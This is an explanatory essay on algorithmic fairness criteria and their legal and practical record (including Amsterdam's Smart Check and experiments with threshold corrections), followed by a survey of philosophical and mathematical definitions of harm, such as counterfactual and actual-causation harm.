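Deferring to the law gives the decision to legislators and courts, which have more authority than a software company to impose a value judgement. But US discrimination law has never adopted one of the criteria outright. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, its dominant doctrine concerns a decision-maker's motives. In certain areas, such as employment and housing, a practice can also be illegal because it unjustifiably harms people of one race or sex, whatever the motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel trace this standard, known as disparate impact, to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company promoted only workers with a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Court ruled against the company, regardless of its intentions, because the diploma had little to do with performing the job. The same disparity would have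 been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

The four-fifths rule therefore identifies disparities that an employer must justify. Suppose an employer in the two-group example hires everyone the tool does not flag. It would hire 50% of one group and 80% of the other. The ratio is 62.5%, below the required 80%, so the employer would have to show that the tool measured something needed for the job. Even the version of the tool that satisfies equalized odds would fail, with a ratio of about 74%.

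New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year. Employers must publish each group's selection rate as a fraction of the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum for that fraction, so an employer can comply while reporting a large gap. In 2019, Idaho legislators went further and proposed requiring equal error rates in pretrial risk tools, but the bill never passed.

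US law also restricts the most direct ways to meet a parity target. A 1991 law bars employers from adjusting test scores by race, a practice called race-norming. A court that set different risk thresholds for Black and white defendants would probably face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a government policy to pass. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors count this in favour of a single threshold.

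Federal agencies have recently retreated from disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed them to make enforcing it a low priority. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively forced companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

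In July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, voted to propose ending the reports that employers file on their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. By October, it was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring and had sent the proposal to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule fit this description.

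The statutes remain in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue, and states such as Illinois and California have broader laws. But a company that designed its hiring tool around federal guidance would have tried to meet a different standard in 2024 than in late 2026, even with the same tool and applicants.

### Asking people

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked which criterion best matches ordinary people's idea of fairness. They showed online participants pairs of algorithms that made different mistakes and asked which discriminated more. Each answer determined the next pair, so a few questions were enough to identify the definition that best fitted a person's choices. Demographic parity fitted best in both scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. It remained the best match when the researchers explained the more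 complicated definitions.

Demographic parity would be a surprising basis for policy in medicine, because it would require a tool to flag equal shares of two groups even if one had far more cancer. People who compare short lists of predictions may choose it simply because the number of flags is easier to notice than a difference in error rates.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) got a different result when they asked 502 online workers to choose between imperfect models for granting bail. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and on every tradeoff a sizeable minority strongly favoured the other side. Participants also did not always want to use the model that more of them considered fair.

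Most people in such surveys will never be subject to the systems they judge. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. A city that surveyed all its residents could therefore conclude that a system was acceptable even though the people applying for benefits objected to it.

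### Decision trees for practitioners

Several guides turn the choice into a series of questions. A well-known one is the Fairness Tree, which Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) included in Aequitas, an auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago. Its first question is whether the user cares about equal representation or equal errors. Users who choose errors must then say whether the decision punishes people or helps them. If it punishes them, the tree leads to measures of false positives, because the worst mistake is to punish somebody needlessly. Decisions that help people lead to measures of false negatives. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) presents a more recent flowchart built from twelve criteria.

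These questions help a designer avoid obvious mistakes, such as equalizing false alarms in a cancer screening programme while missing more tumours in one group. They are less useful in a genuine dispute such as the one over COMPAS, which the Fairness Tree describes accurately but leaves the user to settle. COMPAS belongs on the tree's punitive branch, where the next question is which people the user is most concerned about. If the user chooses the people who receive the punishment, the tree leads to comparing the share of flags that are wrong, which is the same as comparing precision and favours Northpointe. If the user chooses the people who do not deserve punishment, it leads to comparing false positive rates, as ProPublica wanted.

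### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made one of the most careful attempts to put a fairness criterion into practice with Smart Check, a model to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

Reporters later used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. MIT Technology Review investigated with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, and published the story as *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

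The city focused on wrongful flags and wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups, which is the concern behind equal false positive rates. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on the investigation, describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine" that used 15 characteristics, none of them considered sensitive. This kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see why it flagged somebody.

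Leaving out sensitive traits did not prevent bias. In testing, the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learns.

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. Equal error rates could not resolve every objection, because the model would still treat people who ask for help as potential fraudsters.

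The city went ahead with a pilot on live applications. The revised model was still biased, but now against Dutch nationals and women. The Pulitzer Center reports in its summary of the investigation that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city abandoned it because of the remaining bias. The register lists September 2023 as the end date.

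The impossibility theorems do not explain what happened with Smart Check, because the city was not trying to satisfy calibration and equalized odds together. It chose one kind of error to equalize, adjusted the model until the bias it had found was smaller, and then saw a different bias in new applicants. The model's poor effectiveness would have been a problem under any fairness criterion. If flagged applications are hardly more likely to contain errors than others, the investigations burden applicants and bring little benefit.

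### Fairness corrections in eight settings

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) offers broader evidence of how often corrections fail than a single city's experience can. Narla applied one correction to data from eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two settings used the same law school records, so there were seven independent sources. The correction, a program called ThresholdOptimizer, leaves a trained model unchanged and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group. Narla tested it on up to three kinds of model in each setting, for 21 combinations.

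The main measure was the largest gap between any two groups in the share of people who received a positive prediction. The correction was meant to close this gap and so achieve demographic parity. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple and common model.

| Data | Groups compared | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| COMPAS | Race | 54.5 | 71.4 |
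| US census incomes | Race | 30.1 | 34.8 |
| Law school records | Race | 32.9 | 1.1 |
| Student mathematics grades | Sex | 21.2 | 1.0 |
| Healthcare survey | Race | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Across all the models, the correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where the gap had been above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. Narla concludes that an organization should measure the disparity before trying to correct it.

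Much of the apparent failure came from how the gaps were measured. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and only one Native American defendant, so one decision could change the Native American rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the COMPAS gap for logistic regression fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points instead of rising. By that measure, 13 of the 14 large gaps became smaller. The exception was a model of students' grades that had almost memorized its training data. Choosing its thresholds on records outside that data reduced its gap from 23.5 points to 0.7, whereas the original method had increased it to 36.3.

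There is less evidence that corrections harm models that are already nearly fair. It comes from four combinations from two sets of loan data, and the gap grew in three of them, by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. A gap of half a point also has far more room to grow than to shrink.

The consumer loan data show a more serious danger. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio close to parity, at 0.97, but the predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the true rate. If a bank had used these predictions to refuse loans, it would have achieved parity by turning away many more people from every band. Narla notes that the correction also changed what the thresholds were optimized for, so the search for parity may not be the only cause of the increase.

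The loss of accuracy from enforcing parity varied even within one dataset. On the law school records, three models reduced the gap by 96% to 97%, but two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy and the third lost only one. No one could have predicted that difference from theorems about the criteria.

### Lessons for choosing a criterion

Every method of choosing among the criteria depends on a judgement that cannot be derived mathematically. Cost-weighing requires a value for $c$, the Fairness Tree requires the user to decide whose errors matter most, and disparate impact law requires a court to decide what counts as a justification. The test researchers of the 1970s had recognized this by the time they stopped working on the problem. Cost-weighing at least lets other people see the number and dispute it, whereas a designer who adopts equalized odds may never say how many extra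 detentions or crimes they would accept to achieve it.

Institutions still have reason to use formal criteria. Amsterdam's measurements gave the city a reason to stop a system that might otherwise have led it to investigate the wrong people for years. Criteria have worked better for detecting problems than as targets, because a designer can meet a target in ways that help nobody, as happened with the loan model. Even detecting problems requires groups large enough to measure and data the model was not trained on.

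The history also does not show that any one criterion is right for all purposes. Demographic parity did well in one survey, but Congress outlawed a method of enforcing it in employment tests. The arguments for using a single risk threshold in bail decisions are good when the risk estimates are accurate and everyone bears similar burdens, but weaker when either condition fails. The failures in Amsterdam and in Narla's experiments came mostly from models that behaved differently on new people, from tiny samples and from badly chosen thresholds. An institution could have all of those problems even if the fairness criteria did not conflict.

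## Why do philosophers disagree about what harm is?

The fairness criteria conflict because they place incompatible conditions on the same counts of people. Philosophers, by contrast, disagree about harm because they keep finding cases where each other's definitions give the wrong answer. Others then revise the definitions to fit those cases. This has gone on since at least the 1980s, and Zhou's survey *What Harm Means* (2026) still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

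### Five definitions

If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, we can ask what makes Bob's condition a harm, or what makes Ann's throw an act of harming him. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) argues that philosophers often confuse these questions and reject good definitions as a result. Each of the main definitions answers one of the two questions. In the list, "if" means "if and only if".

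- Counterfactual comparative account: an event harms a person if the person would have been better off had it not occurred.
- Temporal account: a person suffers harm if they are worse off than before.
- Non-comparative account: a person suffers harm if they are in a bad state, such as pain, whatever their past or their alternatives. Seana Shiffrin's version requires a state that clashes severely with the person's will.
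- Causal account: an event harms a person if it causes them to be in a bad state. "Bad" can mean bad in itself, worse than before, or worse than if the person had not been in that state.
- Hybrid account: a person suffers harm if they are badly off, or if they have less well-being than before. This is Unruh's own proposal.

### Failing to benefit someone

The counterfactual account is the most popular, partly because it explains why death is usually bad for the person who dies. Even a painless killing deprives the victim of the life they would otherwise have had. The account's best-known difficulty is a case from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harms Robin by keeping them. Bradley thinks Batman merely fails to benefit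 Robin.

In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Klocksiem replies that the verdict depends on what would have happened otherwise, which philosophers usually determine by imagining the possible world most like ours in which the event does not occur. Suppose Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie is selfish, he was probably never going to hand it over, so his decision makes no difference to Jughead. But Hanna points out in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (2015) that Archie might have kept the hat only because a fashion critic mocked it. Had he ignored the critic, Jughead would have received the hat, so the account again counts Archie's decision as harming Jughead.

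Hanna prefers to accept that Batman harms Robin. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin slightly by preventing him from getting the clubs, and does so only by changing Batman's mind. The Joker's persuasion and Batman's decision have the same effect on Robin, so if one harms him, the other does too. This doesn't make every missed act of generosity a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the most similar world without that decision may be one where Batman never had the idea, and Robin doesn't get the Batmobile there either.

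Some people will think losing a set of golf clubs is too trivial to be a harm. A definition could require a minimum loss, but then a large enough gift would raise the same question. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem, 2022) offered a new reply to Bradley's case, and *Doing Harm* responded with three sets of problems for that reply.

Two other cases are harder for the counterfactual account. In one, from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Batman gives Robin very good golf clubs but would otherwise have given him even better ones. The account implies that this harms Robin, even though the gift leaves him much better off than before and Batman could have given him nothing.

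In the other case, by Erik Carlson, Batman must press one of four buttons, which would leave him with a well-being of 100, 90, 10 or 0. If he did not press the 90 button, he would press the 100 button, and if he did not press the 10 button, he would press the 0 button. So under the counterfactual account, pressing 90 harms him and pressing 10 does not. If people have at least some reason to choose a harmless act over a harmful one, Batman has a reason to choose 10 over 90, which is absurd.

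### When something else would have done the damage

The counterfactual account also has trouble with preemption, where one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

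Klocksiem answers by distinguishing harm in some respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, from harm overall. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits the patient overall. Similarly, the heart attack harms Batman by causing him pain, but may not harm him overall. Bradley grants that this is somewhat plausible, since Batman would have little reason to care which of the two killed him.

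Separating the two kinds of harm does not solve every case. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. As Johansson and Risberg point out, Batman would not otherwise have been better off in any respect, so a purely counterfactual test doesn't count this as even a partial harm. Hanna's test does, because it also counts as harmful any event that brings about something bad in itself, such as pain. Johansson and Risberg regard such additions as ad hoc because they do not follow from the counterfactual account.

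Neil Feit suggests that events can also do harm as a group. If neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had occurred, Batman would have lived, so the two together harm him even if neither does so alone. This reasonably describes two independent threats, but it doesn't help when both come from one person. In a case by Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. Knight has been learning to control his anger, and without those lessons he would have dismembered Phil. The counterfactual account implies that the choking benefits Phil overall, and according to Hanna, so does Feit's. Bradley objects that a violent man could then make his attacks beneficial by becoming someone who would otherwise do much worse.

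Hanna responds that, for free acts, we should ask what would have happened if the agent had not acted on the same fundamental intention, rather than what would have happened without this particular act. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil, and Phil would have been better off if Knight had not tried to. This comparison correctly implies that Knight harmed Phil, but it makes the harm depend partly on Knight's intentions. That fits poorly with Hanna's argument about the golf clubs, where only the effect on Robin mattered.

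Immerman proposes a simpler repair in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Under this definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the agent had done nothing to them. Phil would have been better off if Knight had done nothing, so the choking harms him.

*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) gives a counterexample to this definition. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the definition implies that the song harms Brian. The definition could be revised to compare doing nothing with a case where Alexander only sings. But if somebody injects a person with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately, the revised definition implies that each injection harms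 the person, who felt only pleasure. The original counterfactual account handles both cases correctly, so these repairs solve one problem but create others.

### Worse off than before, or simply badly off

The temporal account gives the expected answers about Robin, who is no worse off than before, and Phil, who is. The usual objection concerns a doctor who slows the decline of a dying patient. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the doctor has done no harm. Unruh replies that the disease does harm the patient, and that the temporal account doesn't cover who inflicted the harm. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, builds this distinction into the definition by saying that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than before. The doctor doesn't cause the decline, so the treatment does no harm under this definition.

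However, a person can suffer harm without becoming worse off. Johansson and Risberg imagine a mother who drugs her son while he is recovering from a long illness, making some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up exactly as well off as he was before she drugged him. Judith Thomson has suggested that such a patient is already worse off because his prospects have worsened. Unruh notes instead that he is worse off than before he fell ill, which explains why he suffers harm but not why his mother's act harms him. Neither reply works for somebody born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Unruh considers this the most serious problem for the temporal account.

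The non-comparative account handles that case easily, because pain is bad whether or not it is new. It has more trouble with people who lose something but remain well off. If a brilliant professor takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points, she is still very intelligent, so the account implies that she is not harmed. Shiffrin accepts a similar verdict about a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds this strange, because a thief who took the money would surely harm the billionaire. Rabenberg thinks theft differs from accidental loss by adding a wrong, not a harm.

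Rabenberg also describes a case where being in a bad state does not seem to be enough for harm. A wizard gives you a new right arm to replace one you lost, but it hurts when you raise it and often falls asleep. The wizard has caused you to have a bad arm, yet has helped you. Someone who thinks harm is being in a bad state could say that your condition is a harm but that the wizard has not harmed you. That reply gives up the natural idea that harming people is just causing them to suffer harm.

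Whether the causal account works depends on which kind of bad state it uses. If the state must be bad in itself, a painless killing counts as harmless. If it must be one the person would have been better off without, Batman again counts as harming Robin by giving him the less good golf clubs. Johansson and Risberg also question whether harm always involves causation. If the firing of certain nerve fibres constitutes pain, it harms a person without causing anything further.

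Unruh combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts because each covers cases the other misses. The temporal account covers the professor, who has less well-being than before, and the non-comparative account covers the person born in pain, who is badly off. Unruh answers the objection that this joins two unrelated definitions by replying that in both cases something adversely affects the person's actual welfare. Someone who misses a benefit is only worse off than they could have been.

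This commits Unruh to the awkward verdict that Ann does not harm Bob if she prevents him from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is neither badly off nor worse off than before. Unruh accepts this and says we disapprove because Ann actively prevents a benefit, which can be objectionable even if it is not harmful.

The hybrid account also makes harm difficult to add up. Suppose Dora would have lived for 100 years at a well-being of 100. A potion lowers her to zero, after which she gains one point a year and dies at 100. Her yearly losses are 100, 99, 98 and so on when measured against her starting level, for a total of 5,050. Her yearly benefits measured against zero also total 5,050. The totals cancel out, which implies that nothing bad has happened to her overall, and this is clearly wrong. Unruh concludes that we should not combine harms and benefits measured from different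 baselines.

### People who would not otherwise exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to the non-identity problem, which arises when choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman conceives while she is ill, and her child has a painful condition but a life worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different, healthy child. Her actual child is not worse off than if she had waited, because that child would then never have existed. The child is also not worse off than before. Yet many people think the mother's choice harms the child.

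The non-comparative account can explain this, because the child is in pain. But if creating somebody counts as causing the bad states in their life, the account may also imply that all parents harm their children in some respect. Gardner (2014) rejects the non-comparative account but argues that other explanations based on harm can still work, and later defends a causal account on which creating a person can harm them. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, also concludes that bringing somebody into existence can harm or benefit them. Johansson and Risberg consider a boy who has a good life but dies of a disease soon after turning ten, and think it may be best to suspend judgement about whether his mother harmed him by having him.

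### The cases compared

The table shows whether each account implies that somebody is harmed. Bold marks answers that differ from the common intuition. The temporal column compares people with how they were just before the event. In the causal column, a bad state is one the person would have been better off without, and preventing something counts as causing its absence.

| Case | Common intuition | Counter­factual | Temporal | Non-comparative | Causal | Hybrid |
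|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the golf clubs he bought for Robin | No | **Yes** | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Al breaks Tim's nose, which someone else would have broken anyway | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drug stops a patient from recovering | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A brilliant professor loses a few IQ points | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
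| A child in pain would not otherwise have existed | Yes, for many people | **No** | **No** | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Ann stops Bob from buying a winning lottery ticket | Arguably yes | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes | **No** |

The causal verdict on the child depends on whether that child could have existed without the painful condition.

Every account gives the same result for the golf clubs as for the lottery ticket, because Robin and Bob are both as well off as before and both would have been better off otherwise. A definition based only on how well off people are, were and would have been cannot distinguish the two cases. Someone who thinks that Bob suffers harm and Robin does not needs a definition that also depends on how each lost the benefit. Alternatively, one of the intuitions could be wrong. Hanna suspects that people are quicker to call an act harmful when they think it is immoral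 or has a bad motive, which would explain why interfering with a stranger's lottery ticket seems worse than keeping your own golf clubs.

### Bradley's case for dropping the concept

Bradley judged definitions of harm by seven requirements, which he called desiderata.

- Extensional adequacy: the definition should find harm where it clearly exists and nowhere else.
- Axiological neutrality: it should not presuppose a particular theory of well-being, such as the theory that only pleasure and pain matter.
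- Ontological neutrality: it should allow for different kinds of beings to cause and suffer harm, not only healthy adult humans.
- Amorality: it should not assume that harming is wrong.
- Unity: it should explain what all harms have in common.
- Prudential importance: harm should be worth caring about when people plan their own lives.
- Normative importance: it should make sense to have moral rules against harming people, even for the sake of a greater good.

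Bradley found that no existing account met these requirements and concluded that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. He wanted it to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. He accepted that people have reasons to avoid hurting themselves and others, but denied that "harm" is a useful word for stating those reasons.

Some of these requirements may be too strict. Rabenberg treats them as guidelines and worries about the two that concern importance. If a harm had to be worth much attention, minor harms such as a stubbed toe would not count. Hanna similarly argues that a definition of harm does not have to explain how much each harm matters. Other parts of moral theory, such as theories of rights, could do that.

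Johansson and Risberg dispute Bradley's argument that the concept of harm is confused because attempts to define it have failed. Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble", which they take to mean a collection of unrelated conditions. But some of his counterexamples, such as the golf clubs, show that a definition includes too much, and adding alternative conditions would make it include even more. Bradley also thinks that moral disapproval distorts people's judgements about harm. Johansson and Risberg reply that, if so, philosophers have a reason to discount some of the judgements that conflict with a definition. That is fair, but a philosopher who discounted every inconvenient judgement could defend almost any definition.

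Johansson and Risberg propose that an event harms a person if it adversely affects the person's well-being. By this definition, spraying tear gas in someone's eye harms them, whatever the Joker would otherwise have done, and giving someone good golf clubs does not. When it is unclear whether an event harms someone, as when Batman keeps the clubs, it is also unclear whether the event adversely affects them. Johansson and Risberg see this as a strength, because a correct definition should be unclear in the same cases as the concept it defines.

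The definition avoids counterexamples partly because it leaves "adversely affects" unexplained. Johansson and Risberg reply that the phrase has uses outside ethics. For example, a stock market crash can adversely affect an economy even if another event would have done equal damage. They admit that their definition is in some sense less informative than its rivals. Someone who doesn't know whether Batman harms Robin will learn little from being asked whether he adversely affects Robin's well-being.

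More recent work has not settled the dispute. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that counterfactual accounts get most ordinary cases wrong, not just strange ones. Wingårdh claims that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. Zhou's causal account does not require a fact about what would otherwise have happened, unless causation itself depends on such a fact.

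Other philosophers define harm relative to a chosen comparison. Norcross thinks the context of a conversation determines which alternative to compare an act with, and Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, also includes a contrast in the definition. For example, choking Phil harms him compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with dismembering him. This describes the case accurately, but a rule against harming people would then need to specify the comparison. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and argues that moral theorists can classify some acts as harmful without such a comparison.

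### What kind of failure this is

The evidence against these definitions consists of counterexamples, which do not prove that no definition can work. Each counterexample refutes one definition, and only if the intuition behind it is correct. By contrast, the theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors applies to every possible method of assigning risk scores. Bradley's conclusion generalizes from the accounts he examined, and philosophers have proposed several more since 2012.

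Bradley's requirements are also too imprecise for such a proof. A complete list of harmful events would satisfy extensional adequacy, and only the unity requirement rules it out. A proof would therefore need an exact test for whether a definition is unified. It would also need a set of agreed verdicts, but philosophers disagree about the cases of the golf clubs, the lottery ticket and the child.

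The long record of failed definitions is still some evidence that no neat and informative theory of harm is true, as Johansson and Risberg, with Carlson, have speculated. Even if they are right, a precise definition could be useful within limits, as long as its users knew which cases it got wrong. But it would have to classify the case of Robin's golf clubs as harm or not harm, even though ordinary usage may not settle which it is.

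## How do the mathematical definitions of harm differ?

Since 2022, computer scientists and statisticians have proposed at least three mathematical definitions of harm. Each requires its user to supply a baseline, and the baseline settles cases such as Robin's golf clubs. But people who agree on all the facts about a group of patients can still rank the same treatments differently if they use different definitions.

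### Causal models and a shared example

The definitions are easiest to compare using a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. Some variables, such as a patient's genes, have no equation because their values come from outside the model. To work out what would have happened if a doctor had acted differently, we keep the outside values as they were, change the doctor's action, and solve the equations again. The model can also be an AI system's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm in terms of an agent's internal model of the world, which may be wrong.

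*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example that its critics have also used. A disease kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues say doctors nonetheless favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

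In their causal model, each patient has three independent features. Half are robust, meaning they would survive without treatment. Treatment 1 does nothing for the 40% who are resistant to it, and treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic to it. The table shows what would happen to 100 patients under each option.

| Patients | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
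| Robust, not allergic | 40 | Live | Live | Live |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | Live | Live | Die |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | Die | Live | Die |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | Die | Die | Live |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | Die | Die | Die |
| Total deaths | | 50 | 20 | 20 |

### Counterfactual harm

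Richens and colleagues turn the philosophers' counterfactual account into a formula. An action harms someone to the extent that the same person would have been better off under a default action, which the user of the definition chooses. If somebody takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}\Pr(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

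Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the person would have had under it, $y^*$ is each value that outcome might have taken, and $U$ is the person's utility. The maximum keeps only the cases where the default would have been better. We need the probability because we may not know which kind of patient we have. Averaging $h$ over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

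In the example, let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm is then the share of patients who die after a treatment but would have lived without it. That is 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, which kills the ten patients who are both robust and allergic. Leaving patients untreated also has a harm of 0%, because it is the default against which harm is measured.

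A matching formula for benefit counts the cases where the default would have been worse. Treatment 1 saves 30 patients and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and harms ten. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. Someone who maximizes expected utility will therefore be indifferent between them. To express the doctors' preference, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty for harm:

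$$V = U-\lambda h.$$

With a harm weight of $\lambda$, one unit of harm cancels $1+\lambda$ units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5. Treatment 1 therefore scores higher than treatment 2 at any positive weight. But if a hospital had only treatment 2, treating no one would score higher at any weight above 3, and 50 of every 100 patients would die instead of 20.

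Richens and colleagues also tested the penalty on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a published statistical model of how symptoms respond to dose. With a zero dose as the default, a harm weight of 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

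Penalizing harm is different from penalizing risk. Suppose Alice has made an investment whose return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return will multiply the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. If the assistant also penalizes variance, it will either enlarge the investment or cancel it. It will never take the guaranteed $10, because the penalty includes market swings that the assistant did not cause. If it penalizes harm compared with leaving the investment alone, it will take the $10 when the weight on harm is above about 12.

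### Actual-causation harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, $d$, which may depend on the situation. Suppose someone performs act $x$ and the outcome is $o$, with utility $u(o)$. The act harms a person if two conditions hold.

- H1: the outcome is worse than the default, so $u(o)<d$.
- H2: there is an alternative act $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

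"Caused" has a technical meaning here, from Halpern's earlier work on causation. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we change the act and may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The act was a cause if the outcome changes under some choice of fixed facts. This is how the definition handles preemption. In the case of Batman's heart attack, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, remove the heart attack, and find that he lives.

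The amount of harm comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they later expanded:

$$\text{harm}=\max_{x',\,o'}\;\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\}.$$

The outer maximum covers every alternative that meets the causal part of H2, and the harm is zero if there are none. The loss is the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default and the alternative's utility. For example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, a 20% tip is customary, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is $d=0.2$. If Alice has only $5 in cash and tips $1, the harm is $0.05-0.01=0.04$, since she could not have tipped more than $5. If she has $30 and tips $20, the harm is zero, even though the waiter would have been better off with the other $10.

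Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default for both treatments. Out of every 100 patients given treatment 1, 20 die. Sixteen of them would have lived with treatment 2, so giving treatment 1 instead caused their deaths. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did, so the harm from treatment 1 is 16%.

Treatment 2 also leads to twenty deaths, and sixteen of those patients would have lived with treatment 1. The remaining four would have died of the disease, but treatment 2 killed them first. If we remove treatment 2 but hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them, they live. Treatment 2 therefore caused all twenty deaths, so its harm is 20%.

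The same method gives 46% for leaving patients untreated, a figure Beckers and colleagues do not report. Half of untreated patients die, and all of these would have lived with one treatment or the other, except the 8% of them who are both resistant and allergic. The calculation is $0.5\times(1-0.4\times0.2)=0.5\times0.92=0.46$.

### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe a definition that never compares two possible fates of the same person. It compares the average results for similar people instead. Treatment $a$ is harmful relative to a standard option $s$ if

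$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(Y^{a},a)\mid L=l]<\mathbb{E}[\mu(Y^{s},s)\mid L=l].$$

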